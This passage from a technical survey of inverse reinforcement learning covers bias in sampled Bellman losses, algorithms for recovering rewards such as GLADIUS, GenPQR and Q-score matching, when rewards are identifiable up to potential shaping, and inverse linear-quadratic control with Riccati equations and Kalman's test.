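If the next value is 0 or 10 with equal chance and the discount factor is 0.9, the variance is 25 and the extra term is 0.81 × 25 = 20.25. Even the correct value function has this loss, and more data does not reduce it.

The extra term matters because it depends on V. A method that fits V can lower the loss by assigning the possible next states values that are too similar. Suppose r = 0, Q = 4.5, the bad next state has a known value of 0, and the good one has an unknown value v. The true residual is 0.45v − 4.5, which is zero at the correct value, v = 10. The sampled loss is the average of (0.9v − 4.5)² and 4.5². It is smallest at v = 5, where it is about 10.1, compared with 20.25 at the correct value.

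Sampling two independent next states from the same state and action would solve the problem, because the product of their residuals averages to the square of the expected residual. A simulator can supply both samples, but a recording usually shows only one outcome of each decision.

The extra term causes no bias in two situations:

- If transitions are deterministic, the next value has no variance, so the term is zero.
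- If the values are already fixed and the analyst fits only the reward, the term is a constant. In the example with values fixed at 10 and 0, the sampled rewards Q − γV(s′) are −4.5 and 4.5. Least squares returns their average, which is the correct reward of zero.

In the second situation, the random next states still add noise, but more data reduce it.

### Subtracting the extra term

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, fit Q and correct the loss at the same time. They represent Q by a flexible function, such as a neural network, and add a second function ζ(s,a) that predicts the value of the next state. Each recorded transition contributes −log π(a|s) to the loss, where π is the softmax policy computed from Q. Transitions in which the agent took the anchor action also contribute

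δ² − γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s,a))².

The best ζ is the expected next value. The second square then averages to the variance of V(s′), so subtracting it removes the bias. In the example with unknown v, the corrected loss is (0.45v − 4.5)², which is smallest at v = 10.

The GLADIUS algorithm alternates between improving ζ with Q held fixed and improving Q with ζ held fixed. At the end, it computes the reward as Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a). It never estimates transition probabilities or solves the forward problem.

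The loss is not convex, but Kang and colleagues prove that it satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which means that its slope can be zero only at a global minimum. The proof assumes that the family of functions contains the true Q and that a function's outputs at the recorded points can vary independently. Sufficiently wide neural networks meet the second assumption with high probability. With suitable step sizes, the error in Q then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N samples. The part of the error due to stopping early shrinks at best in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of gradient steps, so halving it takes at least 16 times as many steps.

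They tested the method on a simulated version of Rust's bus problem. Maintenance costs 1 per unit of mileage, replacement costs 5, and mileage rises by one to four units per period up to a maximum of 20. Each bus supplied 100 decisions. The table shows the average percentage error in the recovered reward:

| Buses | GLADIUS | Rust's method | SAmQ | Behavioural cloning | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
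| 50 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 80.6 | 114.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 72.2 | 113.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 | ran out of memory | 46.5 | 119.2 |

Rust's method received the true transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the reward. SAmQ (2023) simplifies the problem by grouping similar states. Behavioural cloning copies the agent's choices by minimising only the first term of the loss, −log π(a|s). It can reproduce behaviour well, but that term doesn't make its Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation.

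IQ-Learn, a popular method from 2021, has a related weakness. It chooses Q so that the resulting policy visits states and actions as often as the expert does. Kang and colleagues point out that this Q need not satisfy the Bellman equation either, so computing a reward from it is not valid. IQ-Learn's error was more than 100 per cent and did not fall with more data.

GLADIUS's advantage over Rust's method depends on how the researchers measured the error. They averaged it over the decisions in the data, and in one comparison more than 99 per cent of the recorded maintenance decisions came at a mileage of 5 or less. None came at a mileage of 10, where the true reward was −10, GLADIUS estimated −9.36 and Rust's method estimated −10.12. An analyst who wants to predict what happens when buses run for longer would do better with the correct linear form, if it is known.

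The basic simulation is also a weak test of the bias correction. Kang's lecture note describes replacement as the anchor action in Rust's application, and replacement always resets the mileage to 1. With that anchor, the next value has no variance, so there is no bias to remove.

Kang and colleagues then added irrelevant variables to the state without labelling them as irrelevant. With 1,000 buses, their method's error rose from 1.2 per cent with two extra variables to 11.4 per cent with 100. SAmQ's error was slightly higher with two and five extra variables, and it produced no result with 20 or more. The experiment shows that the method can ignore many irrelevant variables, but not that it can recover a reward that depends on 100 variables at once.

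### Classification followed by regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* avoids the biased loss by separating the policy from the values. Its method, GenPQR, allows a broader normalisation than an anchor action. The analyst chooses a reference policy μ and specifies the average reward g(s) that μ would receive in each state. A reference policy that always takes the same action gives the anchor normalisation again. The method has three steps:

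1. Train a classifier to predict the agent's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its predicted probabilities, u(s,a).
2. Find the function F that satisfies F(s,a) = u(s,a) − g(s) + γ × the expected value of F at the next state, with the next action drawn from μ.
3. Calculate the reward as F(s,a), minus the average of F(s,·) under μ, plus g(s).

The second step fits F by repeated regression. Each round calculates the right-hand side from the previous F and the recorded next state, then fits a new F to the results. The previous F stays fixed during each regression, so the random next state adds noise but no bias.

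Repeated regression can diverge even with unlimited data if the chosen functions can't represent the new targets, so the error bound for GenPQR includes a term for the functions' worst-case fitting error. GLADIUS needs only the true Q to be in its family of functions, but its guarantee depends on the behaviour of the network's derivatives.

GenPQR's bound also grows when the recorded agent rarely takes the actions that the reference policy would take, and when the agent is nearly deterministic. A small error in a rare action's probability causes a large error in its logarithm. If the smallest action probability is 0.01, this effect makes the part of the bound due to errors in the estimated policy ten times as large. Nearly perfect experts are therefore a poor source of data for this method, although they suit the stationarity methods well.

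The experiments compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, a 2020 method that learns values only from transitions in which the agent took the anchor action. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor action, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91, against 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor action, the gap shrank to 0.60 against 0.70. When the number of actions rose from 5 to 40, the anchor action appeared far less often, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. GenPQR does better when the anchor action is rare because it can learn from every transition.

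A further test used the broader normalisation and a second data set that contained states and outcomes but no actions, as hospital records without treatment details might. These outcomes gave the average reward in each state under the agent's own policy. With 5,000 such trajectories and 20 possible actions, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when GenPQR used an anchor action and only the behaviour data.

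All these simulations had deterministic transitions, so they show that the method works well with little data but not how well it works when the next state is random.

### When the estimated policy is enough

An analyst who only wants to compare policies can stop after the first step. Setting V to zero everywhere in the identity gives the reward log π(a|s), one of the rewards that produce the observed policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that replacing the true reward with log π(a|s) changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so differences in value between policies remain correct.

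In the machine example, a firm that starts with a new machine can either always keep it or replace it whenever it is worn. With the recovered rewards of 0.01, −0.97 and −2, these two policies are worth −8.73 and −9.42. With the log-probabilities as rewards, they are worth −4.82 and −5.51. Always keeping the machine is better by 0.69 in both cases.

The result holds only for the transition probabilities and discount factor under which the agent made its choices. The firm can therefore use the stand-in to compare replacement schedules for its current machines, but not to estimate the value of a sturdier machine, which would wear out at a different rate.

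The same work shows how to compute confidence intervals for these comparisons. Flexible estimates of policies and transitions often converge slowly, and a value calculated directly from them inherits their errors. The proposed estimator adds a correction, averaged over the recorded trajectories, that cancels the first-order effect of these errors. The remaining error consists mainly of squares and products of the original ones, so two errors of about 0.1 leave one of about 0.01. The intervals are valid for large samples if the estimates converge fast enough, every action has a probability safely above zero, and the softmax model is right.

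### How much data reward recovery needs

Belomestny and colleagues study a different normalisation. Among all rewards that produce the observed policy, they select the one with the smallest average square over the states and actions the agent visits. Their method first estimates the policy by maximum likelihood, then finds the function V that minimises this average square for the reward in the identity.

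If the transition probabilities are known, the second step is an orthogonal projection, which cannot increase error, so the error in the reward is no larger than the error in the estimated log-probabilities. GenPQR's bound contains the factor 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9. However, the better bound applies to a reward chosen for mathematical convenience, whereas an anchor can express something the analyst knows, such as the price of an engine.

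The amount of data required depends on the number of state variables d and on the smoothness β of the Q-function, roughly the number of derivatives it has. With N observations, the squared error shrinks in proportion to N^(−2β/(2β+d)), apart from logarithmic factors. For β = 2, halving the squared error takes four times as much data with four state variables and 32 times as much with 16. Belomestny and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same exponent for a version of the problem in which V is known. No estimator can avoid this growth in data without further assumptions, such as a reward made of a few known features.

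The second step is harder when the transitions are unknown, because the least-squares equations contain products of expected next values, and a single recorded transition cannot give an unbiased estimate of such a product. Belomestny and colleagues therefore keep two sets of running estimates. One changes quickly and tracks the intermediate averages, while the other changes slowly and approaches the solution. They also represent the value function with a limited number of known basis functions, and use a second recording that is independent of the one used to obtain the policy.

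They prove an error bound for the complete procedure, but one of its terms contains 1/(1−γ)⁴, which is 160,000 for a discount factor of 0.95. Such bounds are often loose. The work is purely theoretical, so it does not show how the procedure performs on real recordings.

### Recovering continuous actions in stages

A classifier needs a finite list of actions, but a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, replace the classifier with a diffusion policy, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into actions like the expert's. In doing so, it learns how log π(a|s) changes when the action changes slightly. Under the softmax rule, Q changes in the same way, up to a known scale, because V(s) does not depend on the action. The method then works in three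 stages, each of which runs once:

1. Fit a Q-function whose slopes match those of the diffusion policy, and calculate the corresponding V. The slopes determine Q only up to an unknown offset b(s) in each state.
2. Choose the offsets that keep the implied rewards Q(s,a) + b(s) − γ(V(s′) + b(s′)) small in the squared sense, and that give a value of zero to states in which the task has ended. Recalculate V.
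3. Fit a reward to Q(s,a) − γV(s′), with the values fixed.

The sampling bias doesn't affect the third stage, because only the reward changes there, but it does affect the second. While fitting the offsets, the second stage squares a quantity that contains a single next state, so with random transitions it favours offsets that make the next values too similar. The bias would be small in the robot simulations used for the tests, where the current state and action almost completely determine the next state, but it could matter for a person driving in traffic.

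The first stage also requires each recorded action to score higher than slightly altered versions of it. This fits poorly with the assumed agent, which often takes actions slightly worse than nearby ones. Besides the demonstrations, the method needs a second set of recordings from a simple reference policy, such as one that moves at random.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks: three mazes, a kitchen, a robot hand turning a pen and a robot pushing a T-shaped block. Training, including the diffusion policy, took 0.4 to 1.9 hours, 41 to 69 per cent less than the fastest other method on each task. The average correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the next best method and 0.53 for IQ-Learn.

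Removing the offsets made the results worse on all the tasks tested. The reward identity would suggest this, since the slopes of Q contain no information about how values differ between states. Performance also fell with only a half or a quarter of the demonstrations. The theoretical result covers the ideal case, in which a diffusion policy with perfect slopes gives the correct Q up to the offset. It does not show that the second stage finds the agent's true offset, because many offsets are consistent with the same behaviour.

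## Different rewards that produce the same policy

A quantity is identifiable if perfect data would determine it uniquely. Perfect data here means knowing the agent's exact choice probabilities in every state, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Even then, some changes to a reward leave all the choice probabilities the same. An identifiability result therefore has to state what the data leave undetermined, for example by saying that they determine the reward "up to a constant".

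### Changes that leave behaviour the same

Three kinds of change matter most:

- Multiplying all rewards by a positive number has no effect on an agent that always takes the best action, though it does affect one that chooses with some randomness.
- Adding the same constant to every reward has no effect, provided that the agent can't end the task early.
- Potential shaping adds Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) to the reward for going from state s to state s′. The potential Φ can be any bounded function of the state.

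Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping does not change which policies are optimal. The proof adds up the shaping terms along a trajectory:

[Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁)] + γ[Φ(s₁) − γΦ(s₂)] + γ²[Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₃)] + … = Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The total reward therefore changes by Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case in which Φ equals c/(1−γ) everywhere.

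### The exact extent of the ambiguity

For a soft-optimal agent, which is one that follows the soft Bellman equation, potential shaping is the only change to the reward that leaves the policy the same. Kang credits this result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who published it in 2002.

First, suppose that two rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same policy π. By the reward identity, each equals log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), with its own value function V₁ or V₂. Subtracting one from the other removes the policy:

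r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a) = Φ(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) Φ(s′), with Φ = V₂ − V₁.

The two rewards therefore differ by potential shaping.

Second, if a reward r has the values Q and V, then for any Φ, the function Q + Φ solves the soft Bellman equation for the shaped reward. The value of the next state rises by Φ(s′), and the shaping term offsets this increase. Every action in state s gains the same Φ(s), which cancels in the softmax rule, so the choice probabilities stay the same.

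Cao and colleagues confirm the size of the ambiguity by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The choice probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy has only n(k−1) independent numbers. This leaves n degrees of freedom in the reward, one for the potential of each state.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions in tasks of fixed length. It also shows that if the data cover only the trajectories from a given start, rewards for situations that never arise can also change freely.

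### Four rewards for one agent

In the two-state world, an agent can stay where it is or move between A and B, with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that always headed for B showed only that B was at least as rewarding as A. If a soft-optimal agent instead takes the action leading to B 80 per cent of the time in either state, any choice of V(A) and V(B) gives a reward that reproduces this policy exactly. The table shows four examples. Its last column gives a prediction for a changed world, which the next subsection explains.

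| Assumption | Stay at A | Move from A | Stay at B | Move from B | Chooses "move" at A if the door is locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(A) = V(B) = 0 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 80% |
| V(A) = 0, V(B) = 10 | −1.61 | −9.22 | 0.78 | 8.39 | 0.05% |
| Staying pays 0 | 0 | 13.86 | 0 | −13.86 | 99.9999% |
| Reward depends only on the state, r(A) = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 50% |

With both values at zero, the rewards are the log-probabilities of the actions, and the agent has no reason to consider future rewards. Cao and colleagues note that many methods for inverse reinforcement learning implicitly assume this, which treats the demonstrator as short-sighted. With V(B) = 10, the agent receives a reward of −9.22 for moving to B and 8.39 for leaving it.

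If staying has a reward of 0, the reward identity for staying at A becomes 0 = ln 0.2 + 0.1V(A), so V(A) = 16.09. The same identity at B gives V(B) = 2.23. Moving from A then has a reward of ln 0.8 + 16.09 − 0.9 × 2.23 = 13.86, and moving from B has a reward of −13.86.

If the reward depends only on the state, staying and moving give the same reward at A, so the agent's preference must come from the values of the two destinations. The odds of 4 to 1 give 0.9(V(B) − V(A)) = ln 4, so V(B) − V(A) = 1.54. The difference r(B) − r(A) is also 1.54, because both states offer the same choice of destinations.

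Two analysts could fit the same data perfectly with different rewards. One who assumes that staying has zero reward would conclude that the agent receives a large positive reward for crossing from A to B and a large negative reward for crossing back, while one who assumes that reward depends only on the state would conclude that B has a slightly higher reward than A.

### When the ambiguity leads to wrong predictions

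In the original world, all four rewards give the same choice probabilities and rank policies in the same order, but their predictions can differ when the world changes. Suppose that A and B are rooms and someone locks the door from A, so that both actions at A leave the agent where it is. Both actions then lead to the same future, so only the immediate rewards affect the agent's choice. Across the four rewards, the predicted share of "move" choices at A ranges from 0.05 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

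This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's result, which holds under any transition probabilities, because their shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The rewards in the table are attached to actions and reflect the old destinations. In the third row, for example, the agent still receives 13.86 for trying the door even though it never gets to B. Behaviour recorded in the original world can't show whether a reward is for taking the action or for reaching the destination, because the two always occur together there.

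Shaping a reward can change the optimal policy if the discount factor later changes, even if the transitions stay the same. Take an agent whose rewards are all zero, and shape its reward with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at A then gives a reward of 0, moving to B gives −9, staying at B gives 1 and moving back to A gives 10. Every plan from a given state has the same discounted total, so every policy is still optimal. If the discount factor changes to 0.5 and these rewards stay fixed, the optimal policy is to leave B at once and never return. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that such cases exist in every environment where the agent's actions make a difference. If the data can't be used to distinguish rewards that differ by shaping at one discount factor, some of the rewards that fit have different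 optimal policies at another.

### Knowing the reward of one action

Knowing the reward of an anchor action in each state removes the ambiguity completely. Suppose two value functions satisfy the equation for the anchor action, and let D(s) be the difference between them. Subtracting the equations shows that D(s) equals γ times the average of D at the next state. The largest absolute value of D is therefore at most γ times itself, so it must be zero because γ < 1. The anchor can be a different action in each state.

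Kang stresses that an anchor is a normalisation and does not restrict which policies the model can fit. However, an analyst cannot detect a wrong anchor from the data. If the agent's reward in the two-state world depends only on the state, an analyst who assumes that staying has a reward of 0 will still fit the data perfectly but make a false prediction for the locked door. The analyst therefore has to use outside knowledge to set the anchor's reward.

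### Rewards that depend only on the state

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can also be enough to identify the reward. The odds between two actions then determine the difference in value between the states they lead to. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either one from the same state in a single step. If chains of links connect all the states, these differences determine all the values up to a shared constant, and the reward identity then gives the reward up to a constant.

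The condition fails for an agent on a chessboard that must step to a neighbouring square every turn. From a white square it can reach only black squares, and from a black square only white ones, so no link connects the two colours. The colour alternates whatever the agent does, so a bonus for standing on black would not affect its choices. If the agent could also stay where it is, it could reach both colours from any square, and the data would determine the reward up to a constant.

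Cao and colleagues trace the graph condition to Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine (2018), and give a version that is necessary and sufficient. If transitions are random, links between states are not enough on their own, but the condition still works if each state has as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

Unlike an anchor, the assumption that the reward depends only on the state can conflict with the data. In the two-state world, the agent favours B by 4 to 1 in both states, so both observations give a value difference of 1.54. If the agent instead stayed at B 90 per cent of the time, odds of 9 to 1, the observation at B would give 2.44 while the other still gave 1.54, and no state-only reward would fit both. Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares compromise that makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible.

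Fu and colleagues also built a learning method around this idea, called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a learned policy. The classifier uses a score of the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), in the hope that g will capture the reward and h the potential. Kang proves that g matches the true reward up to a constant if four conditions hold:

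- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Transitions are deterministic.
- Every state can be reached from some state in one step, and chains of links connect them all.
- Training reaches its exact optimum.

The score should match log π(a|s), which doesn't depend on the next state. When transitions are random, the score varies with which next state occurs, so an exact match may be impossible.

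### Tasks with a known end

An agent's choices reveal more about its rewards near a deadline, because fewer future rewards affect them. At the last step, only immediate rewards matter, so the agent's choices directly show how much more reward one action gives than another. At the step before, its choices also depend on the value of one further decision.

In the two-state world, suppose that the agent is equally likely to stay or move at the last step and favours B by 4 to 1 at the step before. The even split means that staying and moving give the same reward in each state. The earlier preference must then come from the next state's value, which gives r(B) − r(A) = (ln 4)/0.9 = 1.54 again. The analyst has now inferred from the data that the action does not affect the reward, instead of assuming it.

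The argument requires a reward that stays the same over time and a known final reward. Kim and others proved a result of this kind for deterministic environments in 2021, according to Cao and colleagues, who extend it to random ones. In a deterministic environment, it is enough that the agent can stay in its starting state and that the task lasts at least one step longer than the time needed to reach the most distant state. The chessboard agent fails this test as well, because the colour of its square at each step is fixed from the start.

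### Two agents with the same reward

Without any of these assumptions, the analyst can compare two agents that have the same reward but different discount factors or environments. The reward identity gives an expression for the reward from each agent, and setting the two expressions equal for every state and action produces linear equations in the agents' value functions. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this comparison fails to identify the reward when some potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in exactly the same way.

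Suppose that a second agent in the two-state world has a discount factor of 0.5 and heads for B 68.4 per cent of the time in either state. Its log-odds are 0.77, compared with ln 4 = 1.39 for the first agent. Let D and D′ be the difference V(B) − V(A) for the first and second agents. The extra reward for moving from A instead of staying must be the same for both:

1.39 − 0.9D = 0.77 − 0.5D′.

So must the extra reward for staying at B compared with staying at A:

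1.39 + 0.1D = 0.77 + 0.5D′.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives D = D′, and either equation then gives D = 1.54. The reward therefore depends only on the state. If the second agent had headed for B about 99.9 per cent of the time, the same calculation would have shown that staying earns the same reward in both states and that the crossing itself is rewarded.

The calculation divides any error in the log-odds by the difference between the discount factors. Here that multiplies errors by 2.5, but with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 it would multiply them by 100. Cao and colleagues note more generally that two agents can differ enough for the reward to be recoverable in theory but still be too similar to recover it reliably in practice.

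They did not give a practical way to check whether two environments differ enough, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) do in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They put the coefficients of the equations in a matrix with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each agent's value of each state. With n states, the data determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. The two-state example meets this condition, with rank 3.

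If the agents differ only in their discount factors, the test is simpler. The analyst subtracts the transition matrix of each other action from that of one chosen action and stacks the differences. The stacked matrix must have rank n − 1, which is also the condition for identifying a state-only reward from a single agent. The chessboard agent fails this condition, so observing a less patient agent on the same board would not help.

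In 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, the matrix had the required rank of 35 every time. A grid with 100 states also met the rank condition when the two agents differed only in how often their moves went astray, which was 20 per cent of the time for one and 40 per cent for the other.

Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change a matrix's rank, so Rolland and colleagues add a safety margin. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the second smallest singular value of the matrix whose rank is being tested should exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions. For five actions, a larger discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.028.

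Some rewards cannot be identified no matter how many agents the analyst observes. An agent's actions often have no effect on variables such as the weather or the stock market. A reward for sunny days would never change anyone's choices, so no behaviour can reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove that one such variable is enough to make the full reward unidentifiable.

An experimenter who can design the environments can learn more about the reward, even if the agent always takes the best action. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh let the experimenter decide where each action leads. The agent's choices first identify the best and worst states. For each remaining state, the experimenter then searches for a mixture of the best and worst states that is worth as much to the agent. This recovers a state-only reward up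 to scale and a constant, but few analysts have this much control over the environment of a person they study.

### Weighted features

When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, most potentials change the reward in ways that no choice of weights can represent, which removes much of the ambiguity. The remaining ambiguity is the set of directions in which the weights can change without affecting behaviour.

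Suppose a hiker walks from a car park to a hut 300 metres higher and dislikes both climbing and descending. One route climbs 300 metres. The other climbs 500 and descends 200. The climb minus the descent is 300 metres on every route, so raising the weight on climbing and lowering the weight on descending by the same amount changes the cost of every route equally. If the hiker takes the first route 80 per cent of the time, the two weights must sum to ln 4/2 = 0.69 per 100 metres, but the data don't determine how to divide this sum between them. The division doesn't affect the choice between routes from the car park to the hut, but it does matter if the hiker has to choose between a high hut and a low one.

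Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a general way to find these lost directions. The best total reward a soft-optimal agent can achieve, including its entropy term, is a function of the weights. The lost directions are exactly those that this function's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives) maps to zero. They are the same at every set of weights, so the analyst can find them without knowing the true weights.

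In the hiking example, the Hessian is the covariance matrix of climb and descent across the hiker's trips. Measured in hundreds of metres, a trip has a climb of 3 and a descent of 0 with probability 0.8, or a climb of 5 and a descent of 2 with probability 0.2, so all four entries are 0.64. Multiplying the matrix by the direction (1, −1) gives zero.

If the weights can be recovered in every direction, their Hessian-weighted squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This error can be small even when the weights are far off in directions where the function is almost flat.

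Features can also overcome the problem of variables that the agent doesn't control, but only if they are the right features. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes at random, and compared two versions with productivity shocks of different sizes. With 400 states and an unrestricted reward, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the enlarged matrix reached its required rank of 803, and they recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly.

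### Preferring simple rewards

If the reward can also change over time, the ambiguity is much greater because the potential can differ at every step. In a grid with 25 cells and a task of 50 steps, the potential has 1,250 free values, one for each cell at each step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by choosing the simplest reward that fits, using one of two definitions of simplicity.

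The first definition favours a reward that changes as few times as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending the current period for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour, and then starts a new period. The paper proves that no reward that explains the behaviour has fewer changes, but not that only one reward has this number of changes, so some ambiguity can remain.

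In a simulation with five true changes, the algorithm found all five when it received the exact policy. It needed about eight million trajectories to do as well from recorded behaviour. With one million it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 it found 1.1.

The second definition favours a reward built from as few features as possible, without specifying the features in advance. If the rewards at each step form the columns of a matrix, the number of features needed is the matrix's rank. Minimising rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues solve a convex problem instead, minimising the sum of the singular values.

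They tested whether the result would predict behaviour in new surroundings. After learning from the exact policy in an open grid, the method had to predict an agent's choices in one grid with added walls and another with cells that were hard to leave. The scores below are log-likelihoods, so values closer to zero are better:

| Basis for the prediction | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky cells |
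|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Standard method with a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The reward with few features did almost as well as the true one. In the grid with walls, both older methods did worse than assuming that the agent would behave as before. Preferring a reward with few features worked well here because the true reward had only two.

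### Correct predictions without the true reward

An analyst who only wants to predict behaviour in one new environment may not need to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that the observed environments are enough if and only if every shaping change common to all of them is also a shaping change in the new one. All the rewards that fit then give the same prediction. Their test compares the rank of the matrix before and after adding the new environment.

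The locked door fails the test, so the four rewards give different predictions for it. Observing the agent's choices there would therefore show how much more reward it gets for moving than for staying at A. Together with the original data, this difference determines the whole reward up to a constant.

A change in the discount factor can be easier to handle. The behaviour of two agents with different discount factors in the same environment is enough to predict that of a third with any other discount factor, provided that one action commutes with all the others. An action commutes with another if taking them in either order leads to the same result. An action that leaves the state unchanged always commutes with the others.

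Rolland and colleagues tested whether a recovered reward could predict the right policy under new conditions, using a grid where wind pushes the agent off course. The agent's actions don't affect the wind, so the reward is unidentifiable. But after they had observed agents under four wind patterns, further agents added no information, and the recovered reward produced the right policy under a new pattern. They suspect that the number of agents needed depends on the number of possible wind directions.

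The investment model gave a similar result without restricting the reward to features. Data from two sizes of productivity shock were far from identifying the reward, but every reward that fit the data gave the correct policy for a firm facing shocks 15 times the larger size.

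## When linear feedback reveals a quadratic cost

An agent uses linear feedback when its control is a fixed multiple of the current state, such as a push proportional to the distance from a target. A few numbers, called gains, describe the whole policy. If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the optimality conditions become matrix equations, and an analyst can work out exactly which costs make those gains optimal.

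### The regulator and its Riccati equation

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the problem of controlling a system ẋ = Ax + Bu at the least cost

∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt.

There are n state variables and m controls. The weights are the entries of the matrices Q and R. Q must be positive semidefinite, so xᵀQx is never negative, and R must be positive definite, so every nonzero control has a positive cost.

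The value function of this problem is also quadratic, v(x) = xᵀPx. Inserting it into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation gives the optimal control u = −Kx, with

K = R⁻¹BᵀP

AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0.

The second line is the Riccati equation for a task without a deadline. In the forward problem, Q and R are known, and solving for P gives the gains K. In the inverse problem, K is known, and Q, R and P are unknown.

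With one state and one control, the dynamics are ẋ = ax + bu and the cost is qx² + ru². The first equation gives P = rK/b, and the Riccati equation then gives

q/r = K² − 2aK/b.

Take a = b = 1, so that without control the state grows like eᵗ. For an agent with K = 3, the formula gives q/r = 3. An agent with K = 1.5 also stabilises the system, since ẋ = −0.5x, but the formula gives q/r = −0.75. A negative q would reward distance from the target, so this gain is not optimal for any nonnegative q. Solving the formula for K gives K = 1 + √(1 + q/r). For q ≥ 0 this is at least 2, so under optimal control the state decays at least as fast as it would grow without control.

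### Kalman's test

Kalman found a condition for optimality that does not require solving for the cost. Suppose an engineer cuts the feedback loop at the control, feeds in a wave of frequency ω and measures the wave that comes back. The return difference is the difference between the two waves, relative to the one fed in. Kalman's central theorem is that a stable control law is optimal if and only if the size of the return difference is at least one at all frequencies.

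In the scalar system, the square of this size is

(ω² + (bK − a)²)/(ω² + a²) = 1 + b²(q/r)/(ω² + a²).

The right-hand side is at least one at every frequency exactly when q/r is not negative, so the test agrees with the formula. For K = 1.5 the return difference is only 0.5 at zero frequency. The size of the return difference is the factor by which feedback reduces the effect of variations in the system's components, so feedback with K = 1.5 doubles the effect of slow variations, which no optimal regulator would do.

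Kalman's theorem covers systems with one control. For several controls, Fujii and Narazaki (1984) proved that a complete test needs a geometric condition in addition to the return difference condition.

### Solving for the weights

An analyst usually wants the cost itself as well as proof that one exists. Li and colleagues credit Stephen Boyd and others (1994) with using linear matrix inequalities to calculate Q and R. These are constraints that require a matrix to be positive semidefinite, where the matrix depends linearly on the unknowns. Because K is known, the optimality conditions can be written as

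BᵀP = RK

(A − BK)ᵀP + P(A − BK) + Q + KᵀRK = 0.

Both equations are linear in P, Q and R together. With the requirements on Q and R and a normalisation, such as fixing the trace of R (the sum of its diagonal entries), they form a semidefinite program. A solver either finds a cost that fits or shows that none exists.

Gains estimated from data may fit no quadratic cost, even if the agent is optimal, because a small estimation error can push them outside the set of optimal gains. The analyst can then minimise the squared residuals of the two equations subject to the constraints on Q and R. For K = 1.5 and r = 1, the residuals are P − 1.5 and −P + q + 2.25. The best permitted values are q = 0 and P = 1.875, which leave a residual of 0.375 in each equation. The optimal stabilising gain for q = 0 is 2, so the fitted cost doesn't reproduce the observed gain of 1.5.

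*Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (Nguyen and Dao, 2026) extends this approach to discrete-time systems with unknown dynamics. The analyst chooses R, estimates the expert's gains by least squares, and applies varied controls to a second system with the same dynamics. Data from the second system replace A and B in the matrix inequality. A single convex program then returns a stabilising controller and a matrix Q. This Q is meant to reproduce the expert's gains for the chosen R, but it may differ from the expert's own Q.

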